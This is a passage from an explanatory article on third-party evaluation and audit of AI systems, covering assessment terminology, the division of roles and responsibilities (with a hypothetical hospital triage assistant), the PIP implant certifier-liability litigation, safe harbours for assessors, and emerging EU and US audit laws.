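# Third-party evaluation and audit of AI systems: workflows, roles and evidence

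## What counts as a third-party assessment of an AI system

Third-party assessment of artificial intelligence (AI) is the evaluation, audit or verification of an AI system, or of the company that develops it, by a body outside the organisations that build, sell or use the system. Assessors include government institutes, commercial auditors, non-profit research groups, universities and journalists. Some sign contracts with the developer and see confidential material, while others test whatever the public can access. The systems they assess range from software that ranks job applicants to the general-purpose models of frontier developers, the companies whose models are among the most capable.

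People who assess AI systems took their terms from product testing and financial audit and have never agreed on what they mean. *Assessing AI* (Bogen, 2025), a survey for the US advocacy group Center for Democracy and Technology, found that people use "auditing", "evaluation" and "assurance" interchangeably in some places and to mean quite distinct things in others. A report that a model has passed a third-party audit could therefore refer to months of inspection inside the company or a single test through a public website.

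### First, second and third parties

The terms "first-party", "second-party" and "third-party" come from industrial standards. *Conformity assessment* (ISO/IEC, 2020), an international vocabulary for testing and certification, defines an assessment as first-party when the product's provider performs it. An assessment is second-party when the assessor has a "user interest" in the product, as a buyer does when inspecting a supplier. It is third-party when the assessor is independent of the provider and has no user interest. A consultant who acts for the provider and under its control still performs a first-party assessment, even if the provider does not employ them.

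Writers on AI have mostly changed the meaning of the middle term, "second-party". *FLARE-AI* (2026), a paper on reporting flaws in AI systems, uses "first-party" for in-house, "second-party" for contracted and "third-party" for independent. Farley and Lansang (2025), in *AI Auditing*, reserve "third-party" for people who examine a system without the company's knowledge or approval, and call hired outsiders "external" auditors. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, count anyone outside the team that designs, develops and deploys the system as third-party. Read literally, that would include a colleague from another department. If a developer hires a firm to examine its chatbot and lets it reach its own conclusions, the firm is third-party under ISO's definition, second-party under *FLARE-AI*'s and external under Farley and Lansang's.

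The broad definition at the start of this section includes both hired and uninvited assessors. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, from September 2026, uses the term in much the same way. Because the term is so broad, calling an assessor "third-party" indicates little about independence, which must be assessed separately. Bogen treats independence as a matter of degree and looks at who chooses the systems and the questions, who controls publication, and whether the assessor hopes for more work from the same company.

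Outside assessments can differ greatly in how much they disclose, as two audits of hiring software show. HireVue retained the auditing firm ORCAA, then required readers to accept a legal agreement before seeing the report, which did not disclose how much influence the company had over the wording of the findings. Academics who audited a rival, pymetrics, published their contract, protocol and budget. The contract barred the company from editing or suppressing findings except to protect proprietary information. Other scholars still criticised the pymetrics audit for conflicts of interest.

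### Evaluation, audit, assurance, conformity assessment, certification

These terms differ in what the assessor examines, which criteria the assessor applies, and who receives the result. The assessor may examine a model (the trained network alone), a product (the model with the software, filters and instructions around it) or an organisation (its security, its records and how it decides what to release). A finding about one does not carry over to the others; for example, a company with poor security can have a well-behaved model.

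*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines evaluation as any activity that measures, characterises or analyses the properties of AI systems or of the organisations that run them. It defines verification as confirming whether one specific claim is true, such as a figure for the computing power used in training. "Assessment" covers either or both. An audit also needs specified requirements that exist before it starts. ISO/IEC define it as gathering relevant information about an object and judging objectively how far it fulfils those requirements.

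| Term | What the assessor examines | Criteria | Usual recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | Most often a model or product | None needed; the output can be a bare measurement | Whoever commissioned it, or the public |
| Audit | Model, product or organisation | Requirements fixed in advance | The audited company, a regulator, a court or the public |
| Assurance | The system and the way people built and run it | Good practice, standards, the developer's own claims | Anyone who must decide whether to rely on the system |
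| Conformity assessment | Usually a product, with its documentation | Legal or technical requirements | Regulators and buyers |
| Certification | Whatever the certificate names | The requirements the certificate names | Regulators and buyers |

To illustrate the differences, suppose a hiring tool advances 50 of every 100 male applicants and 30 of every 100 female applicants. New York City's 2021 law on such tools calls for an "impact ratio", the selection rate of one group divided by that of the most favoured group, which is 0.30 / 0.50 = 0.6 for women. Reporting 0.6 is an evaluation. US employment tests generally use a minimum ratio of 0.8, so an assessor who applied that criterion and reported that the tool fell short would have made an audit finding. An assurance provider would also ask where the training data came from and who in the company checks the tool's decisions. A conformity assessment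 under the EU AI Act would include checking whether the developer keeps the technical records the law requires.

Certification is a third party's formal statement that a tool meets the requirements, issued at the end of the assessment and only if the tool passes. ISO/IEC call the statement a declaration when a provider issues it about its own product, and accreditation when it concerns an assessor's competence and impartiality. The term "conformity assessment" does not imply an outside assessor, since providers can carry it out on their own products. EU law uses the term more narrowly than ISO/IEC, to mean the procedure by which a provider shows, before sale, that a product meets legal requirements.

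The distinction between audit and assurance is the least settled. Kim and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University, who have built their own assurance framework, borrow the distinction from business accounting. In their account, an audit examines a system's outcomes, mostly after deployment, to find faults and breaches. Assurance also examines the process that produced those outcomes and continues throughout development and use. It is more constructive and involves working with the developer to reduce risks. They treat audit as one large part of assurance.

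Many writers use "audit" to cover assurance as well, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge. They cite earlier work on "ecosystem audits", which cover the whole development process, and on end-to-end audits, which continue throughout a system's life. ISO's definition also includes audits of management systems and processes, and Brundage and colleagues want frontier audits to cover governance and to continue after release. The Carnegie Mellon distinction is therefore better read as a proposal about tone and timing than as a description of how people use the terms. Most of these usages share a more limited distinction, in which an audit measures something against stated criteria and ends in findings, while assurance is the broader work of giving other people justified confidence.

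### Hard cases

*The consultant who advises and then certifies.* A firm helps a developer build its risk-management system and later issues a certificate for it. The advisory work is first-party if the developer directs it. When the firm issues the certificate, it may be free of the developer's control, which is all that ISO/IEC mean by independence, but it is judging its own advice. It therefore lacks what ISO/IEC call impartiality, which includes freedom from conflicts of interest. Although the certificate is formally third-party, it is close to a self-assessment in substance. The EU's Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms, limits the other services that auditors may sell to companies they audit.

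In 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, made voluntary agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to test models before release. The institute is an outside body and so a third party in the broad sense. ISO's vocabulary lists regulators who protect consumers as second parties, but that category fits the institute poorly because it has no enforcement powers and regulates nobody, although its government may well be a customer. The arrangement's weakness is that a developer can decline to take part. Bogen rated it as moderately independent, since neither side disclosed the terms. METR, a non-profit that has tested models in partnership with their developers, has warned against treating its own work of this kind as meaningful oversight.

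Testing a public product without the company's permission is a third-party evaluation, and it becomes an audit if the researchers fix their criteria beforehand. Researchers at New York University, for example, were studying how Facebook's advertising system might amplify political misinformation when the company disabled their accounts in August 2021, citing its terms of service. Farley and Lansang consider such people "hardly auditors at all", because they can only guess at the data and algorithms inside the system. Bogen places uninvited inquiry at the most independent end of the scale. These views are compatible, because Farley and Lansang are judging access to the system, while Bogen is judging independence from the developer. Under ISO's scheme, a consumer group that tests a chatbot on behalf of the people who use it counts as a second party, even if it is entirely independent of the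 developer.

When a developer runs an academic benchmark in-house and publishes the score, the result is a first-party assessment, because ISO classifies an activity by who performs it. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek et al., 2026) explains why using an outsider's benchmark adds little independence. It separates design authority (who decides what to test and how to score it) from infrastructure authority (who controls the computing power, data, funding and access to the model). In twelve African evaluation projects, evaluators who had design authority but lacked infrastructure authority were never more than partially independent.

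The researchers saw a similar division of labour among government institutes. In a 2025 joint exercise, Kenya's institute wrote tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, while Singapore and the United Kingdom led the testing. The researchers found no documented case of Kenya running a model. Their sample was small, with twelve projects coded from documents, and much of the dependence was on funders and cloud providers rather than on developers under test. The reasoning still applies to those developers, because an academic who cannot run or repeat the test has no way to know whether the published score came from the version on sale or from the best of several attempts.

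### The argument for bringing in an outsider

The usual argument for third-party assessment is that outsiders cannot judge facts they are not allowed to see, while developers, who can see them, have reasons to report favourably. An independent expert, on this argument, can see the facts in confidence and report a conclusion that serves those who must rely on the system better than the developer's own report.

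Brundage and colleagues argue that many details relevant to safety are justifiably kept secret, because they would reveal trade secrets or help attackers, and that interpreting them takes expertise anyway. They expect the share kept secret to grow, partly because developers may use their most dangerous systems only in-house, and tests of public products would miss those systems. The objection is that developers could publish far more than they do, and that tests done from outside are sometimes enough. For example, after *Gender Shades*, a study of error rates in facial analysis by gender and skin tone, three major vendors substantially narrowed the gaps it had measured.

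The premise about incentives has the most everyday support. At a workshop reported in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*, Rumman Chowdhury, head of the testing non-profit Humane Intelligence, said that, as standard practice, companies "write their own tests and they grade themselves". A company can pick a standard that its system already meets, or publish only the flattering results. It may also prefer not to know about problems. ORCAA's founder, Cathy O'Neil, has said that the firm most often loses work because a lawyer fears that an audit will find a problem the client cannot fix and so destroy "plausible deniability". However, developers also lose when their products fail, and internal reviewers sometimes stop a product, as Amazon's did in 2015 with a résumé-screening system that discriminated.

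Readers then have to rely on the expert, as investors rely on financial auditors, who read a company's private books and publish an opinion on them. The objection is that an AI assessor sees only what the developer chooses to show, often just the model's answers to questions, and may soften the report in the hope of being hired again. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient* (2024) argues that seeing only a model's answers is not enough.

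The objections narrow the premises on secrecy and incentives but do not defeat them. The premise about the expert holds only where the assessor has real access and real freedom to publish. There is some evidence that it can hold. Brundage and colleagues report that pre-release tests by the British and American government institutes found safety problems that developers then fixed. This shows that outsiders can find faults, but not that the public can rely on their verdicts. Several of the paper's authors also work for organisations that carry out such assessments. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body of frontier developers, accepts a more guarded version of the premise, that outside assessments may, "where appropriate", help confirm safety claims, add independence of method and supplement expertise.

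The argument also does not provide a standard to assess against. In a fair-lending review of the lending company Upstart, the outside monitor and the company reached an impasse over how to decide whether a less discriminatory model was available, which access and independence could not resolve. Brundage and colleagues concede that auditing needs meaningful standards, costs more as the required confidence rises, and complements regulation without replacing it.

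### From a proposal in 2020 to law in 2026

Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020), in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, set out the proposal that much later work builds on. More than 80 AI organisations had by then published ethical principles, and outsiders had little means of checking whether anyone kept to them. The report suggested giving third-party auditors privileged and secure access to private information, so that they could check developers' claims about safety, security, privacy and fairness. It sketched four forms that auditing might take:

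- an independent body with government-backed powers to police and punish;
- several agencies working entirely within government;
- one or more private expert organisations;
- internal audit, with some of the results made public.

There were no established techniques for auditing AI systems yet, it was unclear who would pay for audits, and the paper expressed doubt that one licence could cover such a varied field. It formally recommended only a task force to research how to conduct and fund such audits. It also mentioned a "regulatory market", in which a government sets the outcomes it wants and private bodies compete to design and carry out the detailed oversight.

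The next year, New York City passed a law requiring independent audits of hiring tools. The Center for Democracy and Technology judges the law too narrow to have changed employers' behaviour much. In September 2026 California's governor signed two bills. One creates a state registry of AI auditors, as CIO Dive reported. The other, SB 813, provides for "independent verification organisations". According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the state will designate these for their expertise in assessing AI risks and in identifying the metrics and methods for doing so. This makes the scheme fairly close to the regulatory market of 2020.

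Other jurisdictions have been slower to write third-party assessment into law. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) finds that the United Kingdom, Japan, Canada, Nigeria, Singapore and the European Union are all building the capacity to evaluate first and leaving mandatory evaluation for later. Where the surveyed jurisdictions do require independent assessment, the requirement tends to come from financial supervision and data protection, and seldom from laws written for AI.

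## Who takes part and who answers for what

Several organisations usually carry out an assessment together, though people speak of "the auditor" as if there were only one. Disputes about the quality of an assessment are often about which organisation did what, and they are easier to follow if one separates the functions before naming any party.

### Seven functions and the parties that perform them

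Consider a hypothetical triage assistant for a hospital's emergency department. The software takes in a nurse's notes and the patient's vital signs and suggests one of five levels of urgency, which the nurse can overrule. Assessing it involves seven functions:

1. Setting criteria. Someone decides, for example, that the assistant must give one of the top two levels to at least 95% of the patients who need immediate care.
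2. Choosing tests. The criterion leaves open which past cases to run and which groups of patients to count separately.
3. Supplying the system, in the version that patients will meet, with its documentation and the data that the tests need.
4. Running the tests.
5. Judging the evidence against the criteria.
6. Deciding what follows, which may be sale, use, repair or withdrawal.
7. Checking the assessors, both their competence and whether they kept to their own procedures.

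The provider, as the EU AI Act uses the term, develops a system or has it developed, and puts it on the market. It supplies the system, often runs the first tests, and decides whether to sell. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system, here the hospital, and it decides whether to use the assistant on its patients. Test-tool developers write the benchmarks and the scoring software. They seldom take part in a particular assessment, but a fault in their scoring code can spoil every assessment that relies on it. A technical tester runs the tools on the system, and an auditor judges the results and signs the report, though one firm often does both jobs. Regulators set criteria, act on results and sometimes test systems themselves, while accreditation bodies check the auditors.

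Patients and nurses usually perform none of the seven functions. NTIA's *Ecosystem Requirements* (2024), from the US government's telecommunications and information agency, recommends training assessors to obtain and use the views of affected communities. For the triage assistant, those views matter most at the start, because testing can't determine how many needless alarms are worth accepting to catch one more stroke, even though a tester can count both the alarms and the missed strokes.

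A regulatory sandbox is a supervised setting in which a provider tests a system with a public authority before sale. Here too, the parties have access to different information. Buscemi, Castignani and colleagues (2026) describe these limits in *The AI Assessment Sandbox Configurator*, drawing partly on their own work as technical testers in one such exercise. The provider cannot see the authority's internal deliberations. The authority may have no right to proprietary details of the model, and the testers may have no reason to read the legal risk assessment. Each restriction is justified, but together they mean that nobody sees all the evidence, so no single party can sensibly answer for the whole result.

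### How nine established regimes divide the work

Other industries decided long ago who inspects what. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compares nine auditing regimes, eight in the United States and one in the EU. The US regimes cover aircraft certification, medical software, company accounts, credit ratings of securities, radio-frequency devices, and cybersecurity at nuclear plants, power grids and defence contractors. The EU regime covers large online platforms.

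Stein and colleagues divide auditing into three steps: developing the audit's methods and rules, including its criteria and choice of tests; collecting the evidence, which includes supplying the system and running the tests; and judging the evidence and writing the report. They treat the checking of auditors as a separate matter and do not cover what happens after the report.

The paper compares regimes by how much of the work a public body does itself and how much it leaves to private auditors. Public bodies did more where the audit was more critical. Criticality depends on how much harm outsiders could suffer, how uncertain the risks are, how costly it is to verify that a company complies, and how sensitive the information is. Where criticality is low, efficiency matters more, and the work can go to whoever already has the staff, skills and access.

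Aviation and radio-frequency devices (equipment that sends or receives radio signals) show the contrast most clearly. In aviation, public bodies take a large part in all three steps. For the security of radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, while public bodies help write the rules and check the auditors. The researchers estimate that US agencies devote about 1,800 staff to this work for aviation and about 8 for radio devices. These estimates are rough because the researchers mostly divided an agency's headcount evenly among its listed tasks.

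| Mark of criticality | How Stein and colleagues measured it | Aviation | Radio devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm to outsiders | Impact and likelihood of a related accident | Medium | Low |
| Uncertainty about the risks | Length of ISO standards and the share still in draft | Medium | Low |
| Cost of verification | How invasive the tests are | High | Medium |
| Sensitivity of information | Strictest secrecy rules that apply | High | High |

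The scores come from the paper's appendix, and the last row conflicts with the main text. There, Stein and colleagues attribute the light public role in radio devices partly to less sensitive information, but in the appendix they score that information as sensitive as aviation's. The contrast with aviation therefore rests on the other three scores, which each differ by one grade. The variety of radio devices may explain as much of the difference, since Stein and colleagues note that there are too many kinds for a public body to audit each one.

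The nine cases show that a regulator can keep control of the rules and the auditors while private firms do the testing, and that in some dangerous industries public staff do most of the work. The cases are not enough to tell which arrangement works better, because Stein and colleagues did not measure how well any of the regimes performs. They assume that a regime works well when its auditors suit the conditions of the industry, and they acknowledge that politics and history also shaped who does what. Their framework has seven possible explanations for nine cases, three of them in cybersecurity, so many different accounts would fit.

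Some of the measures are also crude. To score the harm that medical software could do to outsiders, the researchers used the entry for an accident with dangerous goods in the UK's National Risk Register. The register rates that accident as having limited impact and a likelihood of 1–5%, which is "low" by the paper's thresholds, yet the paper lists medical software as "high".

Medical devices also provide a counterexample. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration assesses them itself, as high criticality would predict. In the EU, manufacturers of riskier devices hire a notified body, an organisation designated by a member state to carry out the assessment. Verbruggen and van Leeuwen explain in *The Liability of Notified Bodies under the EU's New Approach* that most notified bodies are private. Stein and colleagues briefly compared the American regimes with their European counterparts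 and reported no major deviations, but this difference looks like a major one. Products of the same kind carry much the same risks in both places, so criticality alone cannot determine who audits them.

For advanced AI, Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies take part directly in tests that need access to a model's internals or concern critical risks, such as those to national security. Private auditors under public oversight would handle company governance, most security audits and routine benchmarks. Stein and colleagues estimate that a jurisdiction the size of the United States would need hundreds of public staff.

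The advice depends on AI being as critical as aviation or nuclear power, which the study does not settle. AI scores between 1.7 and 2.86 on the study's three-point scale, averaged over all seven factors. The established industries range from 1.43 for accounting to 2.66 for nuclear cybersecurity, so AI could rank almost anywhere among them. The division into steps is useful either way, because a regulator can take on one step without taking on all three.

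### Who chooses the tests

Parties have the most reason to fight over who chooses the tests, because the choice can decide the result before anyone runs them. Suppose the triage assistant gives a high enough level to 98% of urgent patients under 80 but to only 60% of those over 80, who make up a tenth of urgent patients. Its overall rate is 0.9 × 98% + 0.1 × 60% = 94.2%, which fails the 95% criterion. If the test cases leave out patients over 80, the rate is 98% and the assistant passes without anyone falsifying a figure.

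There is a case for letting the provider choose the tests, because it knows how the system handles unusual abbreviations, which hospitals supplied the training data and which faults its engineers have already seen. Stein and colleagues credit internal auditors with product-specific skill and access that outsiders lack. But the provider also knows which tests to leave out to hide the system's failures. It may omit them even without bad faith, since its engineers will naturally test what they designed the system to do. Stein and colleagues also mention oil companies' research on climate change as a case where those who had learned the most had little incentive to share it.

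Brundage and colleagues think auditors should be able to define the metrics and criteria themselves, not merely confirm the results of methods the company has selected. They also want to protect the criteria against gaming, which is hard if the company has written them. But an auditor new to the assistant may choose generic tests and miss faults specific to it. Few people outside the companies that build such systems know them well, and NTIA cites a comment by Anthropic that the concentration of talent inside private AI laboratories reduces the capacity for independent evaluation.

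A regulator has no client to please and can set the same tests for every product, so hospitals can compare the results. But it may not have enough staff. Stein and colleagues asked eleven specialists from AI companies, regulators, universities and non-profits what it takes to audit one advanced model. According to the resulting estimates, thorough adversarial testing, in which experts try to draw dangerous behaviour out of the model, could within a few years require 10 to 100 people for a month. Testing a triage assistant would take far fewer people, but there are many more such products than advanced models.

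Fixed tests also become less useful over time. Buscemi and colleagues argue that no one can prescribe the metrics, thresholds and methods for a sandbox in advance, because each system and sector has its own risks. Companies learn to optimise for a published test. Brundage and colleagues cite Goodhart's law, the observation that people who must meet a target pursue the number and lose sight of what it was meant to measure.

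These objections do not all support the same arrangement, so a compromise is possible. The regulator could set the criteria and a minimum list of patient groups. The provider would have to disclose the weaknesses it knows of. The auditor would make the final choice, even if the provider disagreed, and add cases that the provider has not seen. This arrangement would still need a competent auditor, and it would do little about weaknesses that nobody suspects.

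Recording what nobody tested is a partial remedy under any of the three. The report would list the groups and conditions that the tests did not cover, and each test that someone proposed and someone else dropped, with both names and the reason. The hospital would have learned more from a line reading "patients over 80: not tested, at the provider's request" than from the 98%. The Configurator, a testing platform that Buscemi and colleagues built, draws up each set of tests from a stored description of the system and the purpose of the assessment, so a later reader can compare the tests with that description.

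The record needs numbers as well as names. If the tests include only six urgent patients over 80 and the assistant gets all six right, its true success rate for that group could still be as low as about 61%. At that rate, it would get six in a row right one time in twenty. Writing only "tested" beside that group would be nearly as misleading as leaving the group out.

Disclosing what was not tested is only a partial remedy because the list of untested things is endless. The disclosure is useful only if readers can compare it with an existing list of what an assessor should cover, and whoever writes that list has much of the power that the parties were disputing. Disclosure also doesn't require a hospital to act on what it reads. NTIA nevertheless suggests that openness about an audit's methods and goals may be the most important check on its quality, whether or not auditors have formal credentials.

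### A responsibility matrix for the triage assistant

Brundage and colleagues expect audits of frontier developers to need teams drawn from several firms, and list "accountability dilution" among the hazards. Each firm can assume that another has checked the difficult part. Project managers have long guarded against this with a responsibility assignment matrix, often called RACI after its four letters. Each row is a task and each column a party. For each task, one or more parties marked R (responsible) do the work, and a single party marked A (accountable) must answer for the result. The others must seek the views of parties marked C (consulted) before acting, and tell those marked I (informed) afterwards.

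The parties might divide responsibilities for the triage assistant as shown below. Deciding what follows from the evaluation has two rows because the provider decides whether to sell the assistant and the hospital decides whether to use it.

| Task | Provider | Hospital | Tester | Auditor | Regulator | Accreditation body | Patients and nurses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set the criteria | C | C | I | C | A, R | – | C |
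| Choose the tests | C | C | C | A, R | I | – | C |
| Supply the system and data | A, R | R | I | I | – | – | – |
| Run the tests | C | I | R | A | – | – | – |
| Judge the evidence | C | I | C | A, R | I | – | – |
| Put the assistant on sale | A, R | I | – | I | I | – | – |
| Use it on patients | C | A, R | – | – | – | – | C |
| Check the assessors | – | – | C | C | I | A, R | – |

The tester runs the tests, but the auditor is accountable for them, because a reader of the signed report will assume the auditor made sure they ran properly. The hospital has an R in the third row because it supplies past patient records. The provider has a C beside judging the evidence so that it can correct factual errors, but it has no power over the conclusion. Brundage and colleagues also want companies to have a chance to correct such errors.

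Marking someone as accountable (A) in the table achieves little if they lack the means to act. If the provider refuses access to the system, the auditor is in the same position as the African evaluators who could design tests but had no infrastructure to run them. Marking someone as consulted (C) only requires the others to ask for their views. If the nurses say that the assistant distracts them at busy times, the others can still carry on as before.

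### When an update harms a patient

The matrix is easy to agree to while nothing goes wrong. Suppose version 3.1 of the assistant passes in March, on test cases that include no patients over 80. In May the provider releases version 3.2, which raises fewer false alarms, and the hospital's computers install it overnight. In June a woman of 84 arrives with sepsis but no fever. The assistant suggests level four, the nurse accepts the suggestion, and the patient waits three hours and suffers lasting organ damage.

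The matrix has no row for updates. The parties had agreed who would judge the evidence in March, but they had not made anyone responsible for deciding whether that judgement still applied in May. Two more rows would fix this, one making the provider accountable for reporting every change and the other making the auditor accountable for deciding whether the result still stands. Brundage and colleagues propose a stronger rule for frontier audits, in which findings state the conditions under which they hold and lapse automatically when those conditions change. Under that rule, the March result would have expired with the update, and the hospital would have been using an unassessed product.

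To decide who answers for the harm, an investigator would run the patient's record through both versions. If version 3.1 suggests level two, the update is the likely cause. The provider then answers for releasing it and for what it told the hospital. The hospital answers for letting new software reach patients without its own check, and for whether a nurse on a busy night could realistically overrule the suggestion. The auditor has little to answer for, because its finding concerned a different version. That changes if the auditor had heard about the update or about complaints and still let the hospital rely on the March result.

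If version 3.1 also suggests level four, the fault was there all along, and the omission in March matters. The provider still answers for a product that fails old people. The auditor was accountable for choosing the tests, so it has to explain why they left out patients over 80, the age group most likely to arrive with an unusual form of sepsis. How serious the omission is depends on what the auditor wrote in its report. If it stated plainly that nobody had tested the assistant on these patients, much of the responsibility passes to the hospital, which used it on them anyway. If it wrote only that the assistant had passed, most readers would have assumed the result applied to patients of all ages.

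The others answer for narrower things. The tester answers for having run the chosen tests as the report describes, and the developer of the test tools answers for any error in the scoring code. The regulator must explain to the public why it set a criterion of 95% overall with no minimum for any age group. The accreditation body would have to answer if it had known of earlier careless work by the auditor. The patient, who was at most one of the people consulted, answers for nothing.

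So far, "answering" for something has meant explaining it and putting it right, but an injured patient will also want compensation. The matrix cannot settle that claim because it binds only the organisations that signed it, and a court will apply the law whatever they agreed.

### The breast-implant case

European courts have had to decide whether a certifier owes anything to people hurt by a product it passed. Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French manufacturer, spent years filling some of its breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical gel. Verbruggen and van Leeuwen recount that PIP's notified body, the German certification company TÜV Rheinland, assessed the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008. TÜV announced every visit in advance, never physically inspected an implant or audited the business records, and passed PIP each time. The fraud came to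 light in 2010, and PIP went bankrupt the same year. Hundreds of thousands of women had received its implants. One of them, Elisabeth Schmitt, sued TÜV in Germany for €40,000, and the German Federal Court of Justice asked the EU's court what the law had required of the certifier.

In *Judgment in Case C-219/15 Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (2017), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced inspections, examine devices or read the manufacturer's business records. But once it had evidence that a device might not comply, it had to take all the steps necessary to meet its obligations. The court also held that the purpose of a notified body's involvement in the procedure is to protect the end users of medical devices. It left national law to determine when a notified body that fails in its duties must compensate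 those users, but national rules may not treat such claims worse than similar domestic ones or make them impossible in practice.

Verbruggen and van Leeuwen find the ruling half-hearted. The judges recognised that certifiers must protect patients but gave patients no right under EU law to claim damages when certifiers fail to do so. They also did not specify what kind of evidence should have put TÜV on alert. Verbruggen and van Leeuwen warned that national courts might reach different answers, and the courts later did.

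Germany's Federal Court of Justice made the final ruling against Schmitt in June 2017. It found that, on the facts she had put forward, TÜV neither knew nor should have known of the fraud before she received her implants.

The French litigation took longer and had the opposite outcome. According to the Cour d'appel de Paris (2021), a commercial court in Toulon held TÜV liable in 2013, an appeal court reversed that judgment, and in 2018 France's highest court, the Cour de cassation, annulled the reversal and sent the case to Paris. The women won there in May 2021. In a parallel case that February, a court in Aix-en-Provence ordered TÜV to pay €3,000 to each of more than 13,000 women, according to DW's *PIP breast implants* (2021).

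The two countries' courts differed over what an attentive auditor would have seen. Verbruggen and van Leeuwen write that PIP falsified invoices to make it look as if it had bought the expected amount of medical gel, which would have deceived almost anyone. According to France's Cour de cassation (2023), however, the accounts open to the auditors showed that PIP had bought too little authorised gel for the number of implants it was making, and none in 2004, which was enough to justify an unannounced visit. In a companion judgment, the Cour de cassation faulted an appeal court for blaming the certifiers for the whole period from 2001 to 2010, because the appeal court had itself found that the fraud began in late 2002 and that auditors should have noticed the discrepancy in November 2004. Certifiers are therefore at fault only from the first audit at which a careful assessor would have caught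 the problem.

Le Quotidien du Médecin reported that these rulings settled TÜV's responsibility in France for good. The Cour de cassation took the same position in 2024, according to Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026), a guide for lawyers.

The case is only an analogy for AI. It concerned a medical devices directive that the EU has since replaced, and a certifier with a legal role and the power to inspect, both of which a researcher testing a chatbot through its public website lacks. But the reasoning does carry over to an auditor who holds a provider's records. If the triage company's documents showed that its training data contained no patients over 80, while its brochure promised reliable results for all adults, an auditor holding both would be in much the same position as TÜV with the gel accounts. The more access the auditor had, the harder it would also be for it to claim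 ignorance.

Unannounced visits, the precaution at issue in the French cases, may become rarer. The German certifiers' association TÜV-Verband warns in its press release *Medizinprodukte* that planned EU reforms would largely abolish unannounced audits of medical-device makers. The association's members earn fees from such audits, but they also have reason to fear being required to detect fraud without the means to do so.

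### Protecting assessors without leaving a gap

The threat of such lawsuits can make auditors more careful or make them stay away. Brundage and colleagues worry that auditors will stay away. Auditors typically have far less money than developers or insurers, and the sums at stake in AI could far exceed their fees, so they may sensibly refuse to examine the riskiest systems, where an outside view is most useful. But the auditor is not always the poorer party. In the PIP case, the manufacturer had gone bankrupt, and TÜV's defence lawyer suggested that the women had made TÜV a scapegoat because it was solvent (Euronews, 2021). Few auditors are richer than a frontier developer, though a large certifier may well be richer than a small maker of triage software.

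Assessors also fear retaliation from the companies they assess. A developer might sue over an honest report that damaged its sales or share price. People who test without a contract risk losing their accounts or facing legal action for breaking the terms of service. At a workshop reported by Stanford HAI, Harley Geiger of the Hacking Policy Council said that existing legal protections cover software security testing but need to extend explicitly to work on bias, discrimination and harmful outputs. Nicholas Carlini of Google DeepMind said that when a flaw lies in a model that other companies have built into their products, it is unclear whether the finder should tell the developer, those companies or both. It is hard to say how much research these fears have prevented. Geiger said that real examples would help the case for new protections, which suggests that advocates had few.

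The usual proposal is a safe harbour, a law or promise that protects people from certain consequences as long as they keep to stated conditions. Brundage and colleagues would protect people who test in good faith under disclosed rules, report flaws responsibly and do not misuse sensitive information. The protection would cover account suspensions as well as lawsuits. In a dispute, the tester would have to show that they had met the conditions, so the protection would not amount to immunity. Developers can promise in writing not to retaliate without waiting for legislation.

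According to NTIA's report, ForHumanity, a non-profit that provides audit services, wants certified auditors to be liable for "false assurance of compliance". The report also quotes Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues, who write that fear of legal repercussions can weaken an audit and that professional standards can help set limited conditions for liability. These positions are compatible if standards define what a competent auditor must do and auditors are liable only when they fail to do it.

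The liability gap that Brundage and colleagues warn about would open if neither the developer nor the auditor had to pay for harm within the scope of an audit. A legislature could create it through two steps that each look reasonable. It might shield developers from some lawsuits if they submit to an audit, to encourage audits, and then shield auditors to attract enough of them. An injured patient would then have nobody to sue. Bankruptcy can have the same effect as the first shield, as it did with PIP. If French law had also protected TÜV, the women's claims against both companies would have been worthless. Brundage and colleagues oppose giving developers a broad shield in return for shallow audits by unqualified auditors.

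Much of the conflict over safe harbours goes away when the developer's claims are treated separately from those of an injured patient. Blocking the developer's claims against an honest critic leaves the patient's claims intact. A researcher who found, uninvited, that the triage assistant missed sepsis in old people should be able to publish without fear of being sued by the company. It is hard to justify also blocking the patient's claims against an auditor who ignored a plain warning in the files.

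Conscientious auditors could still face claims they could not afford. The old directive on medical devices dealt with this by requiring notified bodies to carry liability insurance. Brundage and colleagues note that some insurers have begun moving to exclude harms caused by AI from their policies, so AI auditors may find cover harder to buy.

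## What laws require of developers, auditors and regulators

Illinois and California passed laws on AI auditing in 2026. Illinois will require the largest developers to hire an independent auditor every year, while California will regulate auditors without requiring any developer to hire one. The EU's AI Act requires outside assessment of some products before sale and lets the makers of many others assess themselves. It also requires the outside assessors, called notified bodies, to carry liability insurance, as the old directive on medical devices did. The Illinois and California laws have no such rule. Most of these duties have not yet taken effect, and the first compulsory assessments are due from December 2027.

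### High-risk systems in the European Union

The AI Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. A system can be high-risk because it serves one of the sensitive purposes in Annex III, such as hiring, credit scoring, border control or biometric identification. It can also be high-risk because it is a product, or a safety component of one, that requires third-party assessment under the EU laws listed in Annex I, which cover products such as medical devices, lifts and toys.

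The provider assesses its own system for every Annex III purpose except biometrics. Article 43 requires it to compare its quality management, documentation and design process with the Act's requirements, which cover risk management, training data, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy and security. It then signs a declaration of conformity. A company could sell résumé-ranking software across Europe without outside testing, although an employer using the same software in New York City would need an independent audit.

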